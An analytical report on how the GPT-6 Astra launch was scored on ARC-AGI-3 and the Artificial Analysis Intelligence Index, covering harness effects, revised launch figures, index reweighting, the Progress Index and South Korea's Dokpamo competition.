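ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on it. The organisation behind the benchmark also published a score of 62.7% for Astra.

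The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

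At max effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% came from the adapter at high effort, which is a lower setting than max. The adapter runs also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at max effort. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that this was 34 points higher than Astra's best result with the Standard harness.

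TNW also corrected a comparison it had published at launch, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high.

Sol would have benefited from the adapter's features too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score. Tripling Sol's 7.8% here would give about 23%. This estimate is rough, since the effect may differ between sets of games, but it suggests that the harness does not explain most of Astra's lead over Sol.

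Scores from custom harnesses are much less informative about Astra and Anthropic's models. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the public leaderboard. Two models that both score nearly 100% with different harnesses could still differ greatly in ability. The Standard harness allows a clearer comparison, and Astra scores far higher than Opus 5 on it. At launch, it did not settle how Astra compared with the Fable models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted then that Fable 5 had no published result.

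Skill at these games also may not carry over to office work. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capabilities, but warned that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns new environments better than Sol, but weaker evidence of how the two compare on the jobs the Intelligence Index covers.

### OpenAI's changing launch figures

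OpenAI tested Astra on many more benchmarks than the index includes, but it kept changing some of the results after publication, as Forlini reported. That makes them harder to use as a check on the first index score. The table shows some of the changes, with times in US Eastern Time. Lower hallucination scores are better.

| Result in OpenAI's post | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening |
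|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra stayed ahead of Sol on both tests throughout. Its mathematics lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 percentage points to 20 and then to 15, although Astra's own score did not change. The post could therefore serve as evidence that Astra beats Sol at mathematics, but not as a measure of its lead over Fable 5.1.

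Some other changes did not help Astra. For example, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score on a healthcare test from 56.6% to 58.1% and doubled Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test to 11.5%. It later said it might reverse the change to Sol's score because the higher score came from an effort level that customers could not buy.

Even where the numbers stayed the same, the post has two weaknesses. OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort level, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate ability. This may explain why a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, its score at max effort, while the published post used the higher score from high effort. The documentation was also thin. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI had not even disclosed how many questions were in its hallucination test, which is needed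 to calculate a margin of error.

OpenAI also chose which tests to report. The news site EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI created. Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA from those tasks, and Astra lost ground on it. OpenAI may have left GDPval out for reasons unrelated to Astra's performance, but readers could not tell from the launch post whether Astra was weak on these tasks.

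### What produced the score of 61

Astra and Sol had the same total but different results on the individual tests. On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported gains for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects, and on AA-Omniscience. It reported losses on GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR.

The largest gain was probably on AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than Sol's, and its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted it did not know. The rate is much higher than the one in OpenAI's post because the two tests define and measure hallucination differently. If accuracy and avoiding hallucination each made up half of the benchmark's 12% weight, the two improvements added about 2.7 index points.

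Astra's poorer results on agent tasks cancelled nearly all of that advantage. On launch day, Artificial Analysis's separate Agentic Index put Astra at 51 and Sol at 58. If that index combined GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking in the same proportions as the main index, where together they had 34% of the weight, the seven-point gap lowered Astra's main index score by about 2.4 points relative to Sol's.

GDPval-AA can explain only a small part of this loss. Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below Sol's, which converts to 2.25 percentage points. At a weight of 20%, that is less than half an index point. The remaining loss of about 2 index points would have come from τ³-Banking, a simulated bank customer-service test. These are estimates, partly because the Elo figure dates from 9 September, after the company had recalibrated the scale. But they suggest that τ³-Banking did more than any other test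 to hold Astra's score down to Sol's level.

Grading faults may have lowered the first score as well. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis corrected faults in SciCode and AA-LCR, two of the four tests on which Astra lost ground. The faults affected every model, so they would have hurt Astra's position only if it lost more marks to them than Sol did. The two tests had a combined weight of 14%, so to open a 4-point lead over Sol, the corrections would have had to raise Astra's scores on both tests by almost 29 percentage points more than Sol's.

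Most of the first result probably did not come from a calculation error. Astra did better than Sol on some tests in version 4.1.1 and worse on others, and their weighted totals were equal. Whether 61 was too low depends mainly on whether those tests and weights were a fair sample of what people want from a model.

### Why did Astra lose ground on office tasks?

GDPval-AA has only a small effect on the score, but it matters more to this question because it is the test in version 4.1.1 that most resembles paid office work. Models must produce finished work such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis says professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped develop the tasks. Astra trails Sol by 45 Elo points, which means it would win about 44% of their comparisons.

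Astra took fewer turns on these tasks. At max effort it took 24 per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. In each turn, a model takes an action, such as editing a file, and sees the result.

One explanation is that Astra stops too early, before it has checked and polished its work. But the software security company Endor Labs found that Astra took longer than both Sol and Fable 5.1 on its secure-coding test. So if stopping early is the problem, it may be specific to office work, where a model can't run a program to find out whether a report is good enough.

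Another possibility is that OpenAI accepted slightly worse output in exchange for lower costs. Across the Intelligence Index in September, Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. In figures that Artificial Analysis published later, under another index version, raising Astra's effort setting from xhigh to max increased its score from 55 to 57 but about doubled the time per task. Many buyers would accept a small loss of quality for a much lower bill. However, the index doesn't reward low cost, and the 24 turns were already at the highest effort setting, so customers who wanted more thorough work could not get it by raising the setting.

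The AI judges may also have favoured longer or more attractive documents over more accurate ones, which could explain the result. On AA-Briefcase, which rates analysis and presentation separately, Astra beat Sol on analysis but lost on presentation, where Sol still led every model. If GDPval-AA's judges also reward presentation, Astra may have lost comparisons in which its reasoning was better.

The result would still be more than a grading error, since clients and managers also care whether a slide deck is well laid out. The most likely explanation is a real but narrow weakness: Astra analyses office problems better than Sol but produces less polished documents, and has less opportunity to improve them because it works in fewer turns. Testing this would require making Astra spend more turns on the same tasks and asking human professionals to judge the results.

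### Better than Sol, and equal to Fable 5.1?

Two other company-run tests support the claim that Astra is better than Sol. Endor Labs found that Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, scored about 14 points higher than its predecessor, both on writing code that works and on writing code that is also secure. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports that Astra scored 71% and Sol 45% on Chartography, which tests the reading of specialised professional charts.

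These results agree with the ECI and with ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness, even though the tasks have little in common, so the evidence for an overall improvement is strong. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because Astra's lead ranges from a few months of normal progress on the ECI to an eightfold difference on ARC-AGI-3. There are also exceptions besides GDPval-AA, such as DeepSWE, a software test in Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, on which Astra scored 68% and Sol 72%. For some work, a customer could pay 2.5 times as much per token for Astra and get slightly worse results.

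The case that Astra equals Fable 5.1 is weaker and varies by subject. Astra is ahead in mathematics and far ahead on Chartography, where Fable 5.1 scored 46%. Most of the software results favour Fable 5.1. It leads on the software version of the ECI, and Endor Labs found that Astra had closed most, but not all, of the gap with it. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and the evaluation organisation METR that asks models to rebuild complex programs, Epoch's leaderboard showed Astra below even Fable 5, which was almost three months older.

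In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their general scores predicted, which is consistent with this split. Giving software more weight in an index will therefore tend to favour Fable 5.1, while adding mathematics or chart reading will tend to favour Astra. The outside results support placing the two models close together, but they can't show that a tie is more accurate than a small lead for either.

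## How the new tests moved the ranking

On launch day, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 5 index points. The gap shrank to 2 points under version 4.2 and disappeared under version 4.3. Over the same two revisions, Astra went from level with Sol to 6 points ahead. The published scores on individual tests account for almost all of the lead over Sol. Some of the scores needed to explain the tie with Fable 5.1 are missing, but the available ones limit how much each change can have contributed.

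### The four tests added in September

In AA-Briefcase, models work on simulated office projects that span several weeks. For each task, a model receives files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and must produce finished documents. It has no internet access and can take up to 500 turns. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that AI judges check the documents against pass-or-fail criteria and also compare pairs of submissions, separately on analysis and presentation. The company combines the results into one Elo rating.

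Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led this test on 4 September, ahead of Astra. Artificial Analysis put Astra about 85 Elo points above Sol, which is worth 0.64 index points at a weight of 15%. The written announcement gives no figure for Fable 5.1's lead over Astra.

GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents, which total 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Astra passed on 33.2% of attempts, Sol on 28.2% and Fable 5.1 on 26.2%. The test makes up 10% of the index, so Astra gained 0.70 index points on Fable 5.1 and 0.50 on Sol.

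This rule turns small differences in thoroughness into large differences in score. A task has about 13 criteria on average. If the criteria were equally hard and independent, a model that met 91.7% of them would pass about 33% of the tasks, and one that met 90.0% would pass about 26%. Astra's 7-point lead over Fable 5.1 could therefore come from a difference of less than 2 percentage points in the share of criteria met. Even a difference that small may matter to someone who needs every detail of a document to be right.

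The choice of judge may also have affected the GDP.pdf results. Two OpenAI models led the test, and Artificial Analysis lists another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the only judge. For AA-Briefcase, it uses judges from three developers to reduce bias toward models from the same family. However, the GDP.pdf judge does not see which model wrote an answer, and its fixed criteria leave less room for preference than a comparison of two reports. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, uses a Google model as its judge, so grading the same answers with both judges would show whether the choice matters.

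Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands, in areas from software and security to science and media. Each model tries every task three times. Artificial Analysis reported 59.1% for Astra, 52.0% for Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for Sol. The test has a weight of 10%, so Astra's advantage over Fable 5.1 is

0.10 × (59.1 − 52.0) = 0.71 index points

and its advantage over Sol is 1.92. The percentages correspond to 117, 103 and 79 successes in 198 attempts, so Astra's 0.71 points over Fable 5.1 come from 14 attempts.

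In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out 657 workflows in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model earns credit for the share of objectives it completes, but it gets zero for the task if it breaks a guardrail, meaning something it was supposed to leave intact. Software checks the outcome, without an AI judge. Astra scored 68.5% and Sol about 60%. Because the test makes up 5% of the index, that gap accounts for a difference of roughly 0.4 index points.

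The announcement does not give Fable 5.1's score on this measure, but it reports that Astra completed 41.6% of workflows in full and Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%. Because a fully completed workflow earns full marks, Fable 5.1 must have scored at least 32.1%, but less than Astra, which led the test. Astra's advantage was therefore worth between 0 and 1.8 index points.

| Test and version | Weight | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's gain on Fable 5.1, index points | Astra's gain on Sol, index points |
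|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (4.2) | 15% | About 85 Elo above Sol | Above Astra | Below Astra | Negative, size unknown | 0.64 |
| GDP.pdf (4.2) | 10% | 33.2% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (4.3) | 10% | 59.1% | 52.0% | 39.9% | 0.71 | 1.92 |
| AutomationBench-AA (4.3) | 5% | 68.5% | 32.1% to 68.5% | About 60% | 0 to 1.8 | About 0.4 |

OpenAI's launch post had featured both tests added in version 4.3, so its figures are a useful comparison. *GPT-6 Astra贵了2.5倍，但我却没看到期待中的提升* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, calculates Astra's relative lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as only 3.4% in OpenAI's figures but almost 14% in the index company's own runs. With OpenAI's smaller margin, the test would have given Astra an advantage of about 0.2 index points over Fable 5.1 instead of 0.71.

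On AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis's choices reduced Astra's lead over Sol. Astra scored 2.3 times as high as Sol in OpenAI's figures but only about 1.14 times as high under the index's scoring rule, probably because the index gives partial credit. On fully completed workflows, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 30%, close to the 32% in OpenAI's figures. If Sol completed only about 18% of workflows, as OpenAI's ratio implies, counting only full completions would have put Astra 1.2 index points ahead of Sol instead of 0.4. This suggests that Artificial Analysis wasn't trying to widen the gap between OpenAI's two flagships.

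### Where the lead over Sol came from

The next table breaks down Astra's lead over Sol by test, where figures are available. Values are in index points, and a minus sign means Sol did better. The τ³-Banking value is an estimate based on the gap between the two models on the company's Agentic Index. The second-to-last row is what remains of the lead after subtracting the listed tests.

| Source of Astra's lead over Sol | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
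|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| τ³-Banking | −1.9 | −0.7 | Removed |
| GDPval-AA | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | Not included | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | Not included | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Not included | Not included | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Not included | Not included | 0.4 |
| All other tests, and rounding | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| **Published lead** | **0** | **4** | **6** |

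The AA-Omniscience figure for version 4.1.1 is lower than the 2.7 points an even split of the test's weight would give, because the methodology gives accuracy 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination only 4%. The test was still the largest source of Astra's advantage under every version, and it had been in the index since January.

In version 4.3, the four new tests supplied 3.4 of the 6 points that Astra gained on Sol. Most of the rest, about 1.9 points or nearly a third of the gain, came from phasing out τ³-Banking, on which Astra had done badly. Artificial Analysis cut that test's weight from 14% to 5% in version 4.2 and removed it in 4.3.

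The removal may still be justified. All 97 τ³-Banking tasks concern customer service at a single simulated bank, with an AI model playing the customer, while AutomationBench-AA covers six areas of business, from finance to sales. But the case for replacing the old test has to rest on this difference in breadth and on τ³-Banking's questions being public. Someone who runs a customer-service department could reasonably consider τ³-Banking more relevant, and Sol did better on it.

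### How Fable 5.1 lost its lead

Version 4.2 reduced Fable 5.1's lead over Astra from 5 points to 2, but the new tests account for very little of that change. GDP.pdf narrowed the gap by 0.70 points and AA-Briefcase reversed part of that, so their combined effect was less than 0.7 points. Because of rounding, the true reduction could be just over 1 point instead of 3, but even that is more than the new tests can account for.

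The rest must have come from removing GPQA Diamond, changing the weights and correcting the grading. Removing GPQA Diamond cannot have contributed much, since the leading models had similar scores on it. The new weights could have had a much larger effect, because GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking together went from 34% of the index to 15%. If Fable 5.1 led Astra by 10 percentage points on both, that change alone lowered its score relative to Astra's by 1.9 index points.

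Public discussion of version 4.2 focused on the new tests, but the weights of the old ones probably mattered more in the comparison between Astra and Fable 5.1. The cuts to the weights of GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking are at least consistent with the company's later decision to remove both tests. Some of the new weights worked against Astra. SciCode's weight rose from 8% to 10%, and Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on it.

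In version 4.3, the weights stayed the same and two tests replaced two others. Leaving aside small grading changes, the effect on the gap between the models is

0.10 × (Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 − its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1) + 0.05 × (its lead on AutomationBench-AA − its lead on τ³-Banking)

The first term includes the 0.71 points worked out above, plus between 0 and 1.8 from AutomationBench-AA. The announcement does not compare the two models on the tests that left the index, so the full sum cannot be calculated. Removing those tests helped Astra further if Fable 5.1 had led on them, but if Astra had led, part of its apparent gain only replaced an advantage it already had.

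The company's separate Coding Agent Index allows a rough estimate of Terminal-Bench's effect. That index averaged three tests, including an older version of Terminal-Bench, and in September Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.0 there too. Astra's score fell from 67 to 62 and Fable 5.1's from 70 to 62. If nothing else changed, Astra's Terminal-Bench result dropped by about 15 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by about 24, a swing of 9 points toward Astra. At a weight of 10%, that would shift the gap between them on the Intelligence Index by 0.9 points. Because the scores are rounded, the shift could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 points. The models also ran in different coding tools, so the figure is only a guide.

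On that estimate, replacing Terminal-Bench accounts for a little under half of the 2 points that Astra gained on Fable 5.1 in version 4.3. The rest would have to come from replacing τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, a change in how the company handles images in GDP.pdf, and rounding.

### Corrections to the grading

In version 4.2, the company also changed how it marked tests already in the index. For AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, it corrected 16 answer keys and gave the AI grader clearer instructions. The test has 100 questions, so each corrected key can change a model's result by 1 percentage point. Even a model that gained from all 16 corrections would rise by only 0.8 index points at the new weight of 5%. The gap between two strong models would normally change by much less, since the wrong keys had affected both.

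The SciCode change, which stopped the grader from failing slow programs, was similarly limited in how much it could move the ranking. One model would have needed to gain 10 percentage points more than another on SciCode to move ahead by one index point. The company regraded all the results it had but did not say in its announcement how far each model moved.

For GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, the company improved how it samples comparisons and tied the Elo scale to a new reference point. Moving the reference point shifts every model's rating by the same amount. A shift of 100 Elo points on GDPval-AA would move every index score by 0.5 points and leave the gaps between models unchanged. Better sampling can change those gaps, because a rating based on few comparisons may be too high or too low. Nobody outside the company can separate the two effects without each model's ratings from before and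 after the changes.

Together, the corrections look too small to have produced Astra's rise, and all of them would be good practice whatever the ranking. They also make it harder for outsiders to measure the effect of the other changes, because the company released all the version 4.2 changes at once.

### Why every score fell

Each model's score is an average of its own results, so one model's score can rise without lowering another's. But a model's place in the ranking depends on how its score compares with the others. Astra's score fell from 55 to 53 in the revision that took it to joint first place, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57 to 53.

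Scores fell because weight shifted from easier tests to harder ones. GPQA Diamond had contributed more than 5 points to a leading model's score. GDP.pdf had a larger weight but contributed only 3.3 points to Astra's score and 2.6 to Fable 5.1's.

Elo ratings are a partial exception because they depend on the other models in the comparison. The company therefore freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it first adds the model, but the rating on the public page can keep changing. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that an index score recalculated from the published component scores can therefore differ slightly from the official one.

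### How much does a tie at 53 mean?

Published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a 53 could be anything from 52.5 up to 53.5. Two models that both show 53 could be almost a full point apart, and models at 52.4 and 52.6 appear a point apart although the real gap is only 0.2. Fable 5.1's 2-point lead in version 4.2 could have been anything from just over 1 point to just under 3.

Random variation between runs adds to this. If the company's stated confidence interval of less than ±1% means up to one index point either way and the errors of two models are independent, the margin for the difference between them is up to

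√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 index points

Neither the tie in version 4.3 nor the low end of Fable 5.1's lead in version 4.2 settles which model would score higher if Artificial Analysis ran all the tests many times.

The interval does not account for the choice of tasks, which matters because several of the benchmarks are small. If a model solves about 59% of tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, its score on a new sample of 66 would typically be about 6 percentage points higher or lower than that. That alone would move its index score by 0.6 points. The gap between two models would change less if they tend to solve the same tasks, as strong models often do.

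Changing the weights has an effect of similar size. The company later halved the weight of GDP.pdf to 5%. If it had done so in September and given the other 5% to a test on which Astra and Fable 5.1 were equal, Astra would have lost 0.35 points relative to Fable 5.1. That could have been enough to turn the published tie into a one-point lead for Fable 5.1. The 6-point gap between Astra and Sol is too large to come from rounding or run-to-run noise, so it reflects a real difference on these tests, though a different choice of tests could change it.

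### Comparing scores across versions

Between September and November, the same GPT-6 Astra model scored 61, 55, 53 and 57 on the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62 in November, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing that 62 with GPT-6 Astra's launch score of 61 would misleadingly suggest an improvement of only one point.

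The new tests also raised Astra's cost per index task, from $1.67 at launch to $3.26 under version 4.3 and $6.24 under version 5. The cost rose because the newer tests require more work, not because OpenAI raised the price, so costs per task are comparable only within the same version.

The company made the launch result harder to find when it replaced its article on Astra on 9 September. Willison (2026) had quoted the original, which said Astra "sits beside GPT-5.6 Sol in Intelligence". The new text does not mention the earlier score, so anyone who follows an old link to check a quotation could think the quotation was wrong.

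Updating the page helps most visitors, who want to know how models compare now and would be confused by an article that contradicts the current leaderboard. But a dated note giving the original score and index version would have served them just as well and preserved the record.

The Coding Agent Index results were similarly rewritten. The original article gave Astra a 2-point lead over Sol, and the replacement gives it a 7-point lead. Artificial Analysis attributes the new lead mainly to Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 56% and Sol 37% when both ran in OpenAI's Codex tool. Someone comparing the two articles could easily think Astra had improved over the week.

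Artificial Analysis also does not rerun all older models on every new version of the index. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November and switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis had rescored only the newest models for version 5, so Globaia's chart could no longer show developments since 2023.

### The Progress Index

On 27 October, alongside version 5, the company launched the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places old and new models on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability made with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The page uses the Progress Index to chart change over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

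Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. The blogger datamager, who built a similar index for AI models, uses the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as an example. Its questions change every year, but the scoring accounts for their difficulty, so nobody's score drops because the new exam is harder.

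Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, such a scale relies on models that have taken more than one of the tests. Suppose model P scores 73% on an old test and 50% on a new one. Because the model is the same, the new test must be harder. With the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses and a slope of 0.1, it is 10 units harder. If the old test's difficulty is 50, the new test's difficulty is 60, and P's capability is also 60.

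Now model Q comes out and takes only the new test, on which it scores 73%. Its capability is 70, because it did as well on a test of difficulty 60 as P did on a test of difficulty 50. The method puts Q 10 units ahead of P, even though P also scored 73% on the old test and Q never took that test. In practice, one model is not enough to connect two tests, because its result on either may be unusual and the slope is also unknown. The estimate becomes more reliable as more models take both tests.

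The company already collects some of the results that such connections require. It still runs GPQA Diamond and τ³-Banking on new models and reports the results separately, although neither test still counts toward the Intelligence Index. These results would also help it publish old and new index scores side by side.

A scale of this kind solves most of the comparability problems. Replacing an easy test with a hard one does not lower every score, and a model from 2023 can stay on the chart without taking the tests of 2026. The scale has no maximum, so leading models do not bunch together near 100. However, its units and starting point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that only relative changes in the slope of its own index indicate faster or slower progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind that index, argues that a common scale makes it possible to detect sudden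 accelerations in AI capability. A new version of the Intelligence Index that lowered every score could hide such an acceleration.

Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new results arrive, and Globaia notes that this can shift earlier scores by a few points. The same can happen on any scale of this type unless its owner freezes the old estimates. These shifts are usually much smaller than Fable 5.1's drop from 66 to 53 in four days, but they could still reverse the order of two closely matched models.

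The method also assumes that a single general ability explains most of a model's results. This works well for comparing models released several years apart, since newer ones tend to be better at almost everything, but less well for Astra and Fable 5.1, which have different strengths. A Progress Index in September would have avoided the drop from 61 to 53, but the order of the top two models would still have depended on which tests the company chose to include.

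## Who relies on the index and who pays for it

South Korea is the clearest documented case of a government using the Intelligence Index to make a decision. Its Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition, Dokpamo, to develop advanced AI models in Korea. The ministry eliminates teams each round and gives the remaining teams computing power. In the second round, in August 2026, the index counted for 25 of the 100 points.

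### The South Korean competition

Four teams took part: SK Telecom, Upstage, LG AI Research and Motif Technologies, a startup with about 30 employees. In the first round, the ministry had combined benchmarks the teams agreed on with others each team proposed. In a question-and-answer session recorded by Kim (2026) in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination*, officials said this approach had pros and cons, so they switched to one global index.

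The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the models. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) reported the results on 13 August, along with the weights the ministry would apply. A benchmark from Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) counted for 15 points, an expert panel for 35 and users for 25. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reported the ministry's statement that it had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand and that none had objected.

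Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the index, the highest of the four. Five days later the ministry eliminated Motif. The other three teams were each due to get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which would cost about 40 billion won per team to lease for six months. Motif appealed and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry released on 27 August. The table shows the scores as reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

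| Component and maximum points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, original score | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Intelligence Index, converted (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Expert users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
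| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

The index did not change which teams advanced. Motif finished 3.2 points behind the third-placed team, and the gap would have been 6.6 points without the index. Because each index point was worth 0.25 points in the total, Motif would have needed an index score of just over 60 to overtake LG, close to the 61 that GPT-6 Astra received at its launch.

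A few index points could have changed the order at the top. SK Telecom beat Upstage by 0.7 points, equivalent to 2.8 points on the index. The September revisions shifted Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's by 5 points. Reports differ on which version of the index the ministry used. Kim's report says the criteria dated from late June, which would mean version 4.1, while 서 names version 4.1.1. The update between those versions had changed some models' scores by 2 or 3 points.

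Motif complained that the conversion made the benchmark worse at separating the teams. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) pointed out that Motif's 16-point lead over LG had become only 4 points. A 25% weight reduces any gap to a quarter of its size, and the teams were still further apart on the index than on any other component in the table.

But LG would have gone out instead if the ministry had given the best team on the index all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion. Motif's total would then have been 78.9 and LG's 77.6. If the ministry had scaled all five components this way, Motif would still have come last, but by only about 0.6 points. LG would then have finished behind Motif if LG's index score had been little more than a point lower. The effect of a small change in the index therefore depends heavily on the rule a user applies to it.

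이 (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the ministry in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. 이 argued that nobody knows exactly what a given gap in index points means, so a large gap should not decide the result. The index also tests models only in English, which is a limitation for a Korean national programme. On the NIA benchmark, which included Korean, Motif came last, although all four teams were within 0.7 points of each other.

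The ministry's agency dismissed Motif's appeal on 10 September. The notice reportedly gave no reasons, and the ministry said it would explain the decision separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). Motif had already said it would not enter the third round whatever the result.

### Did Motif train for the test?

Motif's high score had also raised suspicions of gaming. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. It advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, including τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, both then in the index. Motif's chief executive said the company had bought the data to make its model better at agent tasks in general, and that the scores rose as a result (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*).

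The two tests made up 30% of the index, so tailored training would have had to raise Motif's scores on them by about 33 percentage points on average to produce its entire 10-point lead over Upstage. A gain that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could have produced part of the lead.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company reported finding no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. In *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, 서 (2026) cites an industry source as saying that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, so it can look for suspicious answers but cannot establish what data a developer used.

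Artificial Analysis replaced both tests in the index within three weeks of Motif's elimination. Korean observers could therefore suspect that the company was reacting to Motif, just as critics elsewhere suspected that it was reacting to Astra. Co-founder George Cameron denied any link with Motif when he visited Seoul on 14 September. He said that the revision was not a reaction to any particular event and that the company had been raising the share of private tests for some time (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

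Cameron's denial is broad enough to cover Astra, but it is only his word, and he did not say when the company had chosen the release date. Still, the Korean case is another reason not to infer too much from the timing.

Astra's first score added to the Korean doubts. On 7 September, 서 wrote that if the index had missed Astra's progress, the government might need to reconsider how it used the index in the third round. But Astra's score cannot have prompted the ministry's review of its methods, which was already under way. On 27 August, a week before Astra's launch, Minister Bae Kyung-hoon had asked whether an evaluation system designed 18 months earlier still suited such a fast-changing field, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*.

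### Citing the index and acting on it

Artificial Analysis's website lists organisations that have publicly referred to the company, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Bloomberg, The Economist, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve. The list does not show what they cited. A bank or newspaper may have used the company's figures on prices or speed rather than the Intelligence Index.

AI companies also quote their index scores when they launch models, which 이 regards as marketing. He thinks the index is the most widely read of its kind but rarely affects decisions. He finds few budgets or licences that depend on the score, and notes that regulators avoid prescribing particular benchmarks because developers would then train for them. The Korean programme is an exception because it converted index points directly into points toward public funding.

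The index probably influences more decisions than the public record shows, because companies and investors rarely publish how they make them. For a company choosing in September between Sol and the more expensive Astra, equal scores were a good reason to stay with Sol. J.P. Morgan's name on a list does not show that anyone bought or sold shares because of the index.

### How Artificial Analysis makes money

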